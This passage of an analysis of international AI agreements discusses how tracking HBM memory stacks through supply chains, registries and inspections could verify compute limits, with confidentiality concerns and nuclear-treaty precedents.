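With only the computing limit, an operator could connect 106 H20s outside the monitoring system, and with only the memory limit, more than two thousand LPUs. The definition covers any accelerator memory, so it also applies to the GDDR7 on an RTX PRO 6000.

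According to the draft's notes, the memory limit is meant to prevent illicit training spread over many small clusters. The main unit is the H100 equivalent because, according to the notes, HBM and other features matter less for training than operations per second.

The draft would put HBM fabrication under monitoring, but it doesn't require makers to declare stacks, and it leaves the methods to an unwritten annex. Its rules for large clusters are more specific. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register, with serial numbers where available, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A register could work for HBM, but advance notice of each shipment would be awkward for an industry that moves perhaps 270,000 stacks a day.

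*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips, whereas a covert data center may be hard to find and developers might spread a training run over many sites. Inspectors would locate the chips once, from declarations or at the plants that make them, and then use cameras or on-chip circuits to confirm that the chips have not moved. The survey's summary does not include a separate task for memory makers.

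*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only three include inspections of chip plants. Koopmanschap and Barten consider production tracking feasible partly because three companies make nearly all HBM, but the system they describe tracks accelerators rather than HBM. The most detailed precedent for a stack balance is still the US license exception for older HBM, which has a 1 percent tolerance.

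### Confidentiality

Declaring stacks would reveal valuable secrets. Shipments to each customer would show how many accelerators Nvidia or Google planned to build and when, and the scrap figures would show a packaging plant's yield. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would both oversee the inspecting body, so Micron might worry about Chinese officials seeing its order book, and CXMT might have the same worry about American officials.

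Governments have agreed to disclose more sensitive information than HBM stack counts. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that nearly all countries disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. The strongest nuclear inspection systems also grew out of weaker ones. Similarly, HBM makers could start by reporting quarterly totals, which analysts already try to estimate, and later move to records of each stack.

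A full system could also limit what inspectors learn. To confirm that a stack arrived, they only need to find its serial number on both the memory maker's list and the packaging plant's list. They don't need its price, its speed or the name of the final customer. Scrap is harder to keep confidential, since inspectors can't verify the losses without learning the yield.

### Existing chips and undeclared plants

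The balance would have to be very precise to support a limit as low as 16 H100s, which contain only 80 stacks. If inspectors couldn't account for 1 percent of 100 million stacks, that would be enough for 12,500 such clusters. Each stack covers about 11 by 11 millimeters and is less than a millimeter thick, so 80 of them take up about 8 cubic centimeters. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a factory. Searching vehicles could reveal a missile but not 80 stacks of memory, so inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers and frequent checks of the store.

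A count that started today would also miss every accelerator already made. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Memory makers' old sales records could set an upper limit on how many accelerators exist, but the number becomes uncertain after analysts subtract everything they know about, as the Huawei estimate shows.

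Finding those chips would require other methods. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They conclude that an agreement would fail at finding hidden chips before it failed at tracking new ones. If production tracking worked, though, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

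Undeclared plants are the remaining danger, because a balance can't include stacks that nobody declares. Baker describes how nuclear inspectors once focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system. Inspectors now also use tips from national intelligence agencies and can investigate suspicious sites.

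A secret HBM plant would be hard to build from nothing because it would need a modern DRAM factory to supply its dies. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise doubt that anyone could hide a plant able to make advanced AI chips today. A small secret stacking line that takes dies from a declared DRAM plant is more likely. To detect one, inspectors would have to start the material balance with the wafers that have through-silicon vias, before the dies are stacked.

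Counting base dies is another check, because every stack has exactly one. For example, SK hynix can make no more HBM4 stacks than the number of base dies it gets from TSMC. The check is weaker for Samsung, which makes its own base dies, and weaker still in China, where even the source of Huawei's HBM is unclear.
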